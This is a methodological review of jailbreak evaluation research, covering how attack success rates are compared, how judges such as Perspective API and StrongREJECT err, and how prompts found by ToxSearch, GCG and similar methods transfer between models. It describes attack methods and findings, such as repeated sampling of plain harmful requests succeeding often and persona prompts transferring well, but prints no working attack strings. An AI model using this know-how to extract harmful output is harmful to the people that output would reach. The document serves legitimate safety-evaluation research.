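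Attack success rates can be precise and still not be comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing them: the underlying probabilities must be comparable (conceptual coherence), and each rate must measure its probability accurately (measurement validity). Comparing two-year survival on one medical treatment with three-year survival on another would fail the first condition, no matter how many patients took part in the trial.

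Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a published comparison on Llama 2 13B Chat. The Generation Exploitation method had a success rate of 89%, and GCG had 31%. GCG adjusted its text for 500 steps and then tested a single answer to each request. Generation Exploitation sampled eight answers under each of 49 decoding settings, which control how the model chooses its words, for a total of 392 answers to each request. A scoring model then chose the most promising one for the judge.

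Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one of 392 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98.

The scoring model doesn't always pick the answer the judge would rate highest, but Chouldechova and colleagues found that this lowers the rate only modestly. They suggest a fairer test would also give GCG 392 attempts, taken from the texts it produced during its 500 steps.

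They then checked whether the decoding settings made the models more vulnerable. For each of 100 harmful requests, they sampled 49 answers from the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat under each of the 49 settings. With one answer per request, about 20% succeeded under almost every setting, except at the highest temperatures. With 49 answers per request, the share of requests with at least one success rose steeply with temperature.

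The two rates diverge because the single-answer rate is an average over requests. If 20 of the 100 requests always succeed and 80 never do, the success rate is 20% with one answer and still 20% with 49. If instead every request has a 20% chance each time, the single-answer rate is again 20%, but nearly all the requests succeed at least once in 49 answers. Raising the temperature moved the models from the first case towards the second. Many requests that had almost no chance of success gained a small chance per attempt, which made at least one success in 49 attempts likely.

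Repeating a plain request can therefore succeed about as often as an elaborate attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests from an earlier benchmark to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of them succeeded at least once. The strongest of 17 attack methods in that benchmark had reached 88% on the same model with about 50 attempts, and most had stayed below 60%. The two studies did not use the same judge, so the figures are not exactly comparable. Still, any method that makes many attempts should have to beat repeated sampling as a baseline.

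An evolutionary search makes many attempts too. A ToxSearch run scores roughly 1,000 prompts once each and reports the highest score. If the target's random choice of words alone pushed 0.3% of its answers above some score, a run would have about a 95% chance of exceeding that score. No one has compared ToxSearch or ToxSearch-S with the obvious alternative of sending each of the 100 starting questions ten times and keeping the highest score. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of a run's top score comes from evolving the prompts and how much from making a thousand attempts.

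The number of attempts also affects comparisons between methods. The January comparison matched ToxSearch and ToxSearch-S by number of rounds, not number of prompts, and the method that tried more prompts would tend to have the higher peak score.

### Judges that err differently on different targets

The second condition, measurement validity, depends largely on the judge. Let α be the true probability that an answer is harmful. Let TPR be the share of harmful answers that the judge flags (the true positive rate) and FPR the share of harmless ones that it flags by mistake (the false positive rate). The expected attack success rate, with one answer per request, is

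E(ASR) = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues apply this to two systems that both give harmful answers half the time. The judge is 80% accurate on each system, but the expected success rate is 0.46 for system A and 0.60 for system B. This happens if the judge flags 76% of harmful and 16% of harmless answers from A, and 90% of harmful and 30% of harmless answers from B. System B looks much less safe only because the judge is more likely to flag its answers.

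If we know the two error rates, we can solve the formula for the true probability:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

With each system's own rates, the formula gives 0.50 for both. If a researcher has checked the judge only on answers from both systems combined, and so uses the average rates of 83% and 23%, the formula gives 0.38 for A and 0.62 for B. The false difference is then larger than it was before the correction. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend that studies report the judge's performance separately for each target and each attack method.

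Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which Claude 2.1 had an unusual way of answering safely, which two judges often misclassified as harmful. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that changing the style of a model's answers could raise a judge's false negative rate, the share of harmful answers it misses, by up to 0.24 on the same dataset. For a target that gives harmful answers half the time, a rise of that size would lower the measured success rate by 12 percentage points. Since models differ in style, a judge's scores may partly reflect how a target writes.

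Beyer and colleagues looked for such effects on a much larger scale. They ran ten attacks against 25 models and had two common judges score more than 5 million answers. The judges were the HarmBench classifier, based on Llama 2 13B, and the StrongREJECT classifier, based on Gemma 2B. StrongREJECT gave lower success rates overall, as expected from its stricter definition of success. But the gap between the judges varied by up to 24% across models and up to 25% across attacks. They had no human labels, so they could not tell which judge was right, but at least one must be inconsistent across targets.

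Beyer and colleagues also give an example in which the choice of judge decides the conclusion. In an OpenAI study, an automated judge scored answers from OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 313 harmful requests. They estimate from a published chart that the judge rated 87.5% of o1's answers and 78.9% of Claude's as safe, a significant difference (p ≈ 0.004). When people checked the answers, the figures were 92% and 90%, and the difference was no longer significant (p ≈ 0.38). The automated judge had underrated Claude by 11 points and o1 by less than 5.

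Judge errors also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, a model that never gives a harmful answer will still appear to fail on 98% of requests after 392 attempts at each. Beyer and colleagues therefore argue that studies with many attempts should account for the judge's false positive rate and, where possible, have people check the answers counted as successes.

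### What people found when they checked

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which shares a researcher with Beyer and colleagues' paper, describes such a check. The researchers used several methods to attack four models, including Llama 3.1 8B, with 100 requests from HarmBench. StrongREJECT scored the answers, and people then labelled about 6,600 of those it had flagged as harmful. Four other judges scored the same answers.

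To compare the judges, the researchers selected equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, so that guessing would be right half the time. On average the judges did only slightly better, and their accuracy depended on the combination of target and attack. For undisguised requests, the HarmBench judge was right on 45% of the answers from Llama 3.1 8B and on up to 58% of those from Gemma 3 27B.

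The researchers labelled only answers that StrongREJECT had flagged, so these figures apply to answers that one judge had already misjudged or nearly misjudged. A search that keeps the highest-scoring answers selects exactly this kind. The figures do not show that judges are no better than a coin flip on answers in general, because the labelled set excludes plain refusals, which make up most of the output and which any judge gets right.

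The paper's figures for how many flagged answers were truly harmful are inconsistent. It reports 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless answers, but gives their shares as 78% and 22%. The percentages are probably swapped, since the paper also reports that answers became rarer as the harm rating rose. If so, only about 22% of the flagged answers were harmful.

The researchers correct success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are truly harmful. In one comparison, this moved Best-of-N, a method that tries up to 10,000 slightly altered copies of a request, from the highest success rate to the lowest. The correction is crude because it ignores harmful answers that the judge missed and treats a request with one flagged answer like a request with many. At a precision of 22%, a single flagged answer has a 22% chance of being harmful, but the chance that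 at least one of five flagged answers is harmful is about 71%, if the errors are independent. The researchers therefore advise collecting several flagged answers per request before counting it as a success.

Two other results are relevant to evolutionary search. Human ratings of harm stayed roughly flat as the attacks progressed, so more optimisation did not reliably produce more harmful answers. The judges were also not reliably right when they agreed, and on some requests they were almost unanimous but mostly wrong. Adding a second or third automated judge to a study may therefore help less than having people label a small sample.

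### Perspective API as the only judge

All scores in the ToxSearch and ToxSearch-S studies come from Perspective API. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study this service, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models. Several of the problems it describes affect how we should read a peak score.

Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs the service, scaled the scores against a dataset in which half the comments were toxic. A score therefore reflects how confident the classifier is, under that assumption, that a comment is toxic. A rise from 0.47 to 0.73 means that this confidence increased, not that the toxicity was about 50% more severe.

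Many studies count a text as toxic if it scores at least 0.7. At that threshold, ToxSearch-S found at least one toxic answer, but the baseline in the same study and the ten original ToxSearch runs found none. All three would have succeeded at a threshold of 0.45. The elite prompts in the original study had an average score of 0.34, so most of the prompts that Shelar and Desell call toxic drew answers that the classifier scored as more likely harmless than toxic.

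Hartmann and colleagues also cite a 2023 finding that the service scored only the first 501 characters of a text, or about 80 to 90 English words. The service's documentation doesn't mention this limit. If it still applied when Shelar and Desell ran their searches, their scores reflect how an answer begins. A target that opens with a polite disclaimer before turning harmful would look safer than one that is harmful from the start, and a search would favour prompts that make the target offensive from the first sentence.

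The classifier also makes systematic errors. In Jigsaw's own early tests, harmless sentences scored as toxic just because they named an identity, such as being gay, and later studies found similar problems with African-American English. This could matter for ToxSearch because one of its operators adds themes such as discrimination and stereotyping to a question. An answer that discusses those themes will often name the groups concerned and might score higher for that reason, even if it condemns the prejudice. Shelar and Desell don't report having people check the answers, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

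Comparisons over time are the weakest, because Jigsaw retrained the model without giving researchers version numbers they could specify. Hartmann and colleagues report that when other researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version of the service, the number labelled toxic fell by 49% and a published ranking of 37 language models changed. An update between the two ToxSearch studies could have contributed to the difference between peaks of 0.60 and 0.47, but nobody outside Jigsaw could tell whether it did.

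Google is closing Perspective API. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will remain active until 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users move to another tool. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access in February 2026, so researchers without access already need a different judge. Those with access can still repeat the ToxSearch experiments this year, though the model may have changed since the original runs.

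Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. Researchers can use them to measure how closely a new judge agrees with Perspective on those texts. However, a search produces new answers that are not in the archive, and each one needs a score before the search can choose the next parents. With a different judge, the search might keep different prompts from the first round onwards. If the search then failed to reproduce the original results, the cause could be the judge, the random choices or a flaw in the original study.

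Any answers that Shelar and Desell have stored would therefore be worth rescoring before the end of the year, with both Perspective API and an open judge whose version stays fixed. Comparing the two sets of scores would show whether the ranking of the methods depends on the judge and would connect the old scale to one that other researchers can still use. For new projects, Hartmann and colleagues recommend open models with clear version numbers, and human labels where possible.

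## Trying found prompts on other models

The easiest way to check whether a search result holds for another model is to replay the found prompts on that model, since this needs no prompt generator and no further selection. ToxSearch replayed its prompts on six models. The results are easy to misread, mainly because the search had picked the prompts for their high scores on the original model.

### The ToxSearch replay

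Shelar and Desell pooled the elite prompts from their runs on Llama 3.1 8B and removed duplicate texts, which left 437 prompts. If a text had several scores, they kept the highest. They then sent each prompt once to each of the six models, using the same sampling settings and Perspective API configuration as in the search.

| Model | Mean toxicity | Median | Standard deviation | Fall in mean from source | Refusals |
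|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (source) | 0.342 | 0.333 | 0.050 | – | 5.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.240 | 0.259 | 0.104 | 30% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.208 | 0.206 | 0.098 | 39% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.193 | 0.218 | 0.117 | 44% | 25.6% |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 0.189 | 0.199 | 0.106 | 45% | 1.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.189 | 0.200 | 0.089 | 45% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.158 | 0.130 | 0.121 | 54% | 43.9% |

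The paper prints "Llama 3.2 1B" next to both sets of Llama 3.2 toxicity figures. The mean of 0.158 must belong to the 3B model, because the discussion says that model had the lowest mean. The refusal rates are clear, since Shelar and Desell label each one in a chart.

The paper contradicts itself about which models the prompts worked on best. In the introduction and conclusion, Shelar and Desell write that they saw the strongest transfer "on other models in the LlaMA family", but in the abstract and results they write that the small Llama 3.2 models resisted most. The table supports the abstract for the 3B model, which had the lowest mean. The 1B model scored slightly higher than Phi and Gemma, so it stood out only for its refusals. The table doesn't support the introduction, because the two models with the highest means, Qwen and Mistral, come from other developers.

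The abstract also reports that toxicity fell by "roughly half on most targets", but it fell by half or more only on Llama 3.2 3B. On the other five models, it fell by between 30% and 45%.

The order of the middle four targets (Mistral, Llama 3.2 1B, Phi and Gemma) is uncertain. Their means lie within 0.019 of one another. Each mean would have a standard error of about 0.005 if the 437 prompts were independent. If the prompts carry only as much information as 83 independent ones, the standard error is about 0.011, and if only as much as 20, it is about 0.023. Because every model received the same prompts, comparing the models prompt by prompt would be more precise than comparing their means.

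Even the highest scores in the replay were moderate. Each target's maximum was between 0.399 and 0.543, below the common threshold of 0.7. These maxima are the best of 437 single answers, so the prompts behind them would probably score lower if someone tried them again.

### Why scores fall on a second try

A prompt that a search keeps because of one high score tends to score lower when it is tried again. The first score reflects both how well the prompt usually works and luck in that particular answer, while a new answer is on average neither lucky nor unlucky. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It is also why students who get the top marks in one exam tend to do a little worse in the next.

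Write μ for the mean score of all the prompts that the search tried, and r for the reliability of a single score. Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between prompts, and the rest comes from chance. If a prompt first scored x, its expected score on a second try on the same model is

μ + r(x − μ).

The formula is exact if the scores follow a normal distribution and approximate otherwise. Because it is linear in x, it also applies to the average of a selected group.

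Shelar and Desell report neither μ nor r, so the following inputs are invented for illustration. Suppose that μ is 0.15 and r is 0.5. The expected mean of the 437 prompts on a second try is then

0.15 + 0.5 × (0.342 − 0.15) = 0.246.

So the mean would fall by 28% even on the same model. Qwen's mean was 0.240, only slightly lower than that. With a reliability of 0.8, the second mean would be about 0.30, and most of the fall on Qwen would reflect a real difference between the models. With a reliability of 0.3, the second mean would be about 0.21, the same as Mistral's mean and lower than Qwen's.

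Shelar and Desell kept the highest score of each repeated text, which may have raised the source mean further, because the best of several scores depends more on luck than a single score does.

To measure the loss from changing models, researchers therefore need fresh answers from the source model as a baseline. Shelar and Desell report no toxicity scores from such a retest. Their source figures appear to be the scores from the original search, because the lowest of the 437 is 0.2786 and fresh answers would almost certainly include lower scores. The standard deviation is also about half as large on the source as on the targets. This is consistent with reused search scores, since a search that discards low scores narrows the spread on the source model, but answers from other models can still fall anywhere on the scale.

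The 25 refusals that Shelar and Desell count for Llama 3.1 8B are harder to explain. A plain refusal should score close to zero, but every source score is at least 0.2786. The refusal detector may have flagged answers that began with an apology and then became toxic. Or Shelar and Desell may have sent the prompts to the source model again and reported the refusals from that second round but not the toxicity scores. In that case, those scores are the baseline that the comparison lacks.

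With the invented retest mean of 0.246 as the baseline, Qwen's toxicity would be 98% of the source's rather than 70%, and Llama 3.2 3B's would be 64% rather than 46%. The ranking of the six targets would not change, because the search did not select prompts by their scores on any of them. The replay is therefore better evidence of how the targets differ from one another than of how much toxicity drops when the prompts are used on models other than Llama 3.1 8B.

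### Refusals and milder answers

A target can have a low mean because it often refuses or because its answers are mild. If a share q of its answers are refusals with an average score of s, and its other answers have an average score of a, then the overall mean is

m = q × s + (1 − q) × a.

Solving for a gives (m − q × s) / (1 − q). Shelar and Desell report m and q, but not s. If we assume refusals score about 0.02, Llama 3.2 3B averages about 0.27 on the prompts it answers. That is higher than Qwen's overall mean of 0.24, although Llama 3.2 3B had the lowest overall mean of the six targets and Qwen the highest.

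The result depends heavily on the assumed score for refusals:

| Assumed average score of a refusal | Llama 3.2 3B, answers only | Llama 3.2 1B, answers only | Qwen 2.5 7B (no refusals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

A refusal could well score more than 0.05 if it names the group or crime the question was about. The reported quartiles allow a rough check for Llama 3.2 3B. If every refusal scored lower than every real answer, the upper quartile of all the model's scores would be just above the median of its real answers. The upper and lower quartiles are 0.224 apart, so a lower quartile of about 0.02 would put the upper one at about 0.24, close to Qwen's median of 0.259. The safest reading is that Llama 3.2 3B was about as toxic as Qwen when it answered.

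This casts doubt on Shelar and Desell's suggestion that the small Llama models resisted both by refusing and by giving less toxic answers when they did not refuse. Unless refusals scored well above 0.05, refusing accounts for nearly all of the difference from Qwen. The same calculation also partly supports the paper's introduction. If refusals scored 0.02, the two Llama models would have the highest averages among real answers, so the prompts would have worked best within the Llama family whenever they got past a refusal. Shelar and Desell do not make this argument, and their figures are too coarse to confirm it.

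Phi and Gemma rarely refused, so their low means must come from milder answers, unless the program missed refusals. It detects them by matching text patterns, which Shelar and Desell describe in the June 2026 study as short phrases such as "can't help", so it would miss refusals worded differently. Phi's scores are spread almost as widely as Llama 3.2 1B's, which would be unsurprising if some of Phi's low-scoring answers were refusals the program missed.

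Whether the refusals are stable also matters for safety. Llama 3.2 3B refused 192 of the 437 prompts, but it received each prompt only once. If it always refuses the same 192, it is reliably protected against those prompts. If it instead refuses every prompt 44% of the time, it would refuse only 19% of prompts twice in a row, and a persistent user would soon get an answer. Sending each prompt several times would distinguish these cases.

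### The starting questions as a baseline

A model that gives a toxic answer to an evolved prompt might have given one to the original question too. To find out what the search added, researchers need to try the original questions on every target model as well.

For a target T, the gain from the search is

gain(T) = mean score of evolved prompts on T − mean score of starting questions on T.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the starting questions average 0.15 on Llama 3.1 8B and the evolved prompts average 0.25 on a retest, a gain of 0.10. If the starting questions average 0.20 on Qwen, the gain there is 0.04. If they average 0.06 on Llama 3.2 3B, the gain is again 0.10. By this measure, all the improvement carried over to Llama 3.2 3B and less than half of it to Qwen. The reported means put the two models in the opposite order.

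The comparison should match each evolved prompt with the starting question it came from. A few questions may have produced most of the elites, and if those questions were unusually effective from the start, comparing against a plain average over all 100 questions would overstate the search's effect. Some of the 437 prompts may be unchanged starting questions, since the program can label those as elites too.

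Trying the 100 questions once on each of the six targets would take 600 answers, fewer than a single ToxSearch run. Without those answers, it's hard to assess the claim in the conclusion that the prompts "retain substantial toxicity on other models", because some or all of that toxicity may come from the original questions.

### The dispute over universal suffixes

Long before ToxSearch, researchers disagreed about how well adversarial suffixes carry over between models. These suffixes, also called triggers, are often meaningless strings that methods such as GCG append to a request. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou and colleagues introduced GCG and claimed that its suffixes transferred broadly, including to commercial models they had not optimised against.

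*Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) summarises the figures behind that claim. Suffixes made for the open models Vicuna and Guanaco succeeded more than 85% of the time on GPT-3.5 and more than 45% on GPT-4 and the first version of Claude.

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested whether adversarial triggers transferred among 13 open models. They found that transfer was inconsistent and concluded that the triggers "are not universal". Models whose safety training used preferences between answers were extremely hard to attack, even with triggers optimised directly on them, unlike models fine-tuned only on examples of good answers.

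Zou and colleagues showed that some suffixes work on several models, including well-known commercial ones. This is compatible with Meade and colleagues' finding that a suffix that works on one model cannot be relied on to work on another. Developers have reason to take copied attacks seriously, but they cannot estimate how vulnerable an untested model is from a suffix's success on other models.

Meade and colleagues also optimised triggers on the resistant models themselves. Those triggers failed too, so the models seemed to resist this type of attack, rather than just being a bad match for triggers made on other models. Other types of attack might still have succeeded.

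### Replay studies from 2025 and 2026

Several newer studies use larger sets of prompts than ToxSearch or choose them more carefully. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) used GCG to make 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful questions on four models, or 10,000 suffixes per model. They kept both failed and successful suffixes, so their figures for the source models do not depend on selecting lucky successes. When they mapped which suffixes worked on which questions, they also left out questions that a model would answer without any suffix, which removes much of the uncertainty about starting questions that affects the ToxSearch replay. A Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters judged the answers and agreed with human raters 98.65% of the time in a separate check.

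Ball and colleagues tested transfer between Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 3B in both directions, and found that suffixes made on Llama worked better on Qwen than suffixes made on Qwen worked on Llama. They describe this as transfer from a more aligned model to a less aligned one. The same difference could appear even if both sets of suffixes were equally strong, because Qwen was the easiest of the four models to attack with its own suffixes and Llama 3.2 1B was much harder. Comparing both sets on the same target would be a fairer test of whether attacks found on a difficult target are stronger.

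Some questions were easy to attack with many different suffixes. Some suffixes worked on many questions, while others failed on the question they were made for but worked on different ones. The result of a replay therefore depends partly on which questions it includes, so a small set of questions could make transfer between the same two models look strong or weak.

Cai and colleagues tested whether attacks made for large models also work on much smaller ones. If they do, a company could defend a large model by running incoming prompts on a small one first and blocking those that lead to unsafe answers. The researchers made about 30,000 attack prompts from 50 harmful requests, using three automated methods against three models with 14 to 72 billion parameters. They then collected about 4.2 million answers from six models with at most 1 billion parameters. Transfer was uneven and was strongest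 on two of the smallest models, OPT-125M and SmolLM-135M.

Their transfer rate counts a success only if the prompt works on both models. It is therefore the product of two quantities:

transfer rate = share that works on the source × share of those that also works on the new model.

Suppose one attack method succeeds on 40% of requests on the source model and half of those successes carry over to another model, so its transfer rate is 20% of all requests. A second method succeeds on 90% and 30% of its successes carry over, for a transfer rate of 27%. The second method has the higher transfer rate, although its successful prompts are less likely to work on another model. Reporting the source success rate separately from the share of successes that carry over would avoid this confusion.

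Cai and colleagues also found that collecting more answers per prompt, up to 35, changed the transfer rate little and sometimes lowered it. This is largely because they average over all of a prompt's answers, and a larger sample makes an average more precise but not higher. The chance of at least one success would rise with the number of answers, as it did when Chouldechova and colleagues sampled plain requests repeatedly. The small changes Cai and colleagues saw may come from their sampling procedure, which picks answers differently when it has to produce more of them.

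Sampling several answers to each prompt is still useful in a replay. Cai and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each GCG prompt and found that many prompts drew an unsafe answer from a small model only some of the time, so a single try would often have missed them. ToxSearch collected only one answer per prompt from each target, so its highest scores understate what the same prompts could produce over repeated tries.

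Cai and colleagues used ordinary harmless tasks as a baseline, and these almost never led to unsafe answers. This baseline suits their purpose, because a filter has to separate attacks from normal use, but it does not show that the attacks transferred. Very small models may have little safety training and might answer the 50 harmful requests without any attack, so the right comparison would again be those requests on their own.

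Transfer looks much stronger in *GUARD* (2025), whose method builds role-playing scenarios to test whether models follow safety guidelines. The researchers replayed scenarios made for one model on others, choosing from GPT-3.5, Vicuna 13B, LongChat 7B and Llama 2 7B. They report success rates of around 75% on the Llama-based models, and in most cases higher rates than with PAIR, a method in which one language model rewrites prompts to attack another. But these targets date from 2023, and the three open ones all derive from Meta's Llama models, so transfer among them is weak evidence about transfer between current models from different developers.

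A replay can also use prompts that didn't come from a search. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) uses one fixed set of prompts to test transfer between all 380 ordered pairs of 20 open models, and relates the results to how similarly the models represent text internally.

### Replay and fresh search

Weak results in a replay do not show that a target is safe, because the search selected the prompts without any information about it. The search may have discarded the prompts that would have worked best on that target. ToxSearch scored roughly 1,000 prompts in each of its ten runs, but only 437 distinct prompts entered the replay. A prompt that Llama 3.1 8B always refused could not become an elite, even if Qwen would have given it a highly toxic answer.

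Researchers could measure this by also replaying a random sample of the discarded prompts on Qwen. If these scored as high as the elites, selecting prompts on Llama was no help against Qwen. Much higher scores for the elites would mean that the selection favored prompts that exploit something the two models share. Regression to the mean distorts the comparison with the source scores but not this one, because both groups would be scored on new answers from Qwen, which wasn't used to select them.

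A fresh search adapts to the new target. If Shelar and Desell had run ToxSearch on Llama 3.2 3B, it would have dropped the prompts the model refused and bred new ones from those it answered. In the replay, the model answered 245 of the 437 prompts, perhaps about as toxically as Qwen did, which would give a search plenty of prompts to build on. The replay cannot show whether the high refusal rate would then persist and hold down the final score, or only delay the search by a few rounds without lowering the score much.

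A weak prompt generator or a small search budget can also make a fresh search fail on a target where prompts found on another model succeed at once. RainbowPlus succeeded on only 6% of requests when it searched on GPT-4.1 Nano, and Dang and colleagues did not report testing that model with the prompts RainbowPlus had found on easier models. If those prompts had worked, the low figure would have been due more to a poor search than to the model's safety.

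It is therefore best to report replay and fresh search side by side, allowing each the same number of answers from the target. A third test would start the new search from the old prompts instead of the original questions. If it reached the same score as the fresh search in far fewer rounds, the old prompts would help an attacker even where simply replaying them looked weak.

The second research question in ToxSearch is how far toxic prompts evolved on one model transfer to others. Its replay measured something narrower, which was how single answers to selected prompts scored on six models. Shelar and Desell list transfer across target models as future work in their January 2026 study. Running seven new searches on each of the six targets would take about a week at the speed of their June study, assuming the other models run about as fast as Llama 3.1 8B.

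## Why prompts transfer between some models and not others

In the ToxSearch replay, results differed widely between targets, and the small Llama 3.2 models refused most often. But the replay had only one source and six targets, which was too few to explain the differences. Researchers have proposed two main explanations. One is that prompts transfer between models that represent text in similar ways. The other is that a prompt exploits peculiarities of the model it was made on and so loses its effect on others. Both can be partly true, but they lead to different expectations about an untested model.

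### Strength on the source and similarity between models

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested the first explanation on 20 open models (seven Llama, seven Gemma and six Qwen) with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They combined 313 harmful requests with 33 known attack strategies into 10,329 fixed prompts and collected ten answers to each prompt from every model. Following the StrongREJECT instructions, GPT-4o Mini scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how helpful and harmful it was.

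A prompt's strength is the mean of its ten scores on the source model. It counts as successful on the target model if the highest of its ten scores there reaches 0.5. Success is the easier standard because one high score in ten tries is enough.

Strength is the steadier measure. If a single score has a reliability of r, the mean of ten has a reliability of

10r / (1 + 9r),

which is 0.91 when r is 0.5. This matters because scores varied greatly between answers to the same prompt. For nearly one prompt in five, the ten answers included both the lowest and the highest possible score.

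To measure similarity, Angell and colleagues gave each model 10,000 harmless instructions and recorded its internal representation of each one, a long list of numbers taken four-fifths of the way through the network. For every instruction, they then found the 100 others with the nearest representations in that model. Each neighbour counts as a link, and the similarity of two models is

links found in both models / links found in at least one.

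If an instruction A has neighbours B, C and D in one model and B, C and E in another, the models share two of the four distinct links, so their similarity is 0.5. In general, two models that share a fraction s of their neighbours have a similarity of s / (2 − s). Neighbours picked at random would give a similarity of about 0.005, and Angell and colleagues rarely saw values above 0.5.

For each of the 380 ordered pairs of models, they then calculated how well a prompt's strength on the source predicts its success on the target. Their measure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the chance that a random prompt that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than a random prompt that failed. A value of 0.5 means that source strength predicts success no better than chance, and 1 means that every successful prompt was stronger on the source than every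 failed one. For example, if three successful prompts had source strengths of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, and two failed prompts had 0.3 and 0, the successful prompt would be stronger in five of the six comparisons, giving an AUROC of 0.83.

The AUROC depends on how the prompts are ranked, not on how many succeed. Even if only 1% of prompts work on a target, the AUROC is 1 as long as they are the ones that were strongest on the source. It can also be high simply because some strategies work on almost every model and others on almost none. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, the later version of the study, reports that prompts asking the model to play a persona transferred far more often than prompts written in a cipher, and takes this as a sign that attacks in natural language exploit representations that models share. But in a talk about the work, Angell (2026) noted that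 a model may not understand a heavily disguised request, so differences in ability could also contribute.

### A one-sided relationship

Angell and colleagues averaged the AUROC over both directions of transfer, reducing 380 ordered pairs to 190 points. This suits a similarity measure that has no direction, but it hides cases where source strength predicts success well in one direction and poorly in the other.

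No pair of highly similar models had a low AUROC, but some dissimilar pairs had a high one. Among these models, high similarity therefore seems sufficient but not necessary for transfer. If prompts fail on one model, that is some evidence that they will fail on a very similar model, but almost no evidence about a dissimilar one. In the paper, the researchers call similarity "a strong predictor" of transfer, while in his talk Angell said it "loosely correlates". Angell's description fits the data better, since low similarity predicts little.

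The correlation was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the relationship strengthens with model size. The evidence for this is weak because only six models are that large, giving 15 pairs, and three of the six are successive versions of the 70B Llama model.

Even the full set of 190 pairs contains much less information than 190 independent observations. Each model belongs to 19 pairs, so one unusual model can shift 19 points at once. Suppose that the transfer score of models i and j is

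y_ij = μ + a_i + a_j + e_ij,

where μ is the overall average, a_i and a_j are the models' own contributions, and e_ij is specific to the pair. With 20 models, the average score over all pairs has a variance of

σ²_a / 5 + σ²_e / 190.

An analysis that treated the pairs as independent would calculate the first term as σ²_a / 95, which is 19 times too small. If that term dominates, the true standard error is more than four times the calculated one. A sounder check is to leave out one model at a time, then one family at a time, and see whether the pattern holds.

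Another problem is that 57 of the 190 pairs join two models from the same family, and these pairs tend to be the most similar. Models in the same family often share training data and probably share much of their safety training, and developers sometimes train the smaller ones to imitate the larger ones. They could therefore have similar representations and similar weaknesses without the representations causing the weaknesses. The 133 pairs that cross families offer a fairer test, but they still involve only three developers. If we count each family as one observation without an exception, the 95% upper bound on the rate of exceptions is 63%, the same as for three search runs without a failure.

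A listener at Angell's talk suggested an exception, a Llama model before and after its refusal training. The two versions would represent harmless prompts almost identically but refuse very differently. Angell replied that harmless prompts make the test harder to pass, so a correlation found with them is more impressive. That is a fair defence of the method, but it doesn't answer the counterexample. The study included no such pair, because all 20 models had already been trained as chat assistants.

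Ball and colleagues studied a direction in a model's internal activations that researchers have associated with refusing. In their data, how well a suffix transferred was strongly related to how much the plain request activated this direction, how far the suffix pushed the activations away from it, and how large the shifts in other directions were. Similarity in meaning between the prompts was only weakly related to transfer. A similarity measure based on refusal might therefore handle the Llama counterexample better than one based on harmless prompts.

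### Making two models more alike

Shared training history could explain the correlation, so Angell and colleagues also changed the similarity directly. In three pairs of models from different families, they trained one model to imitate the other's answers to harmless questions. Similarity rose in all three pairs. Between Qwen 2.5 14B and Gemma 2 27B, it went from 0.28 to 0.42, so the share of common neighbours rose from about 44% to 59%.

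Transfer rose in all three pairs as well. Prompts that were strong on the altered model worked better on the imitated model than prompts that had been strong before the training. This was true of both the fixed prompts and new ones made on the altered model.

This is stronger evidence than the correlation because the researchers changed one model and kept the target the same. The developers and original training data also stayed the same, so they cannot explain the rise in transfer. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* states in its conference abstract that increasing similarity in this way "causally increases transfer". The experiment supports the claim that the training as a whole increased transfer, but it is less clear that similarity was the reason.

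Training the other model changed which of the fixed prompts counted as strong on it, but did not affect the target's answers to them. If the training also made that model harder to attack, only the most powerful prompts would still have counted as strong, and those tend to work on many models. Transfer would then have risen even if the two models had not become more similar.

Researchers could test whether similarity explains the rise in transfer by giving the model the same amount of training on a third model's harmless answers. If it does, transfer to the original target should rise less. Training within a single model family could be another control, because Angell and colleagues found that it barely changed similarity. The timing also leaves room for doubt, because similarity rose early in training and then levelled off, but transfer did not follow the same curve. Angell and colleagues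 suggest that this is because they measured similarity at only one layer, whereas transfer depends on the whole model.

### Prompts that fit their source too closely

In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) try to explain why transfer fails. They argue that the text an attack adds to a request draws the source model's focus away from the words that reveal harmful intent. Because the attack adjusts this text until it works on the source model, the text comes to depend on that model's parameters.

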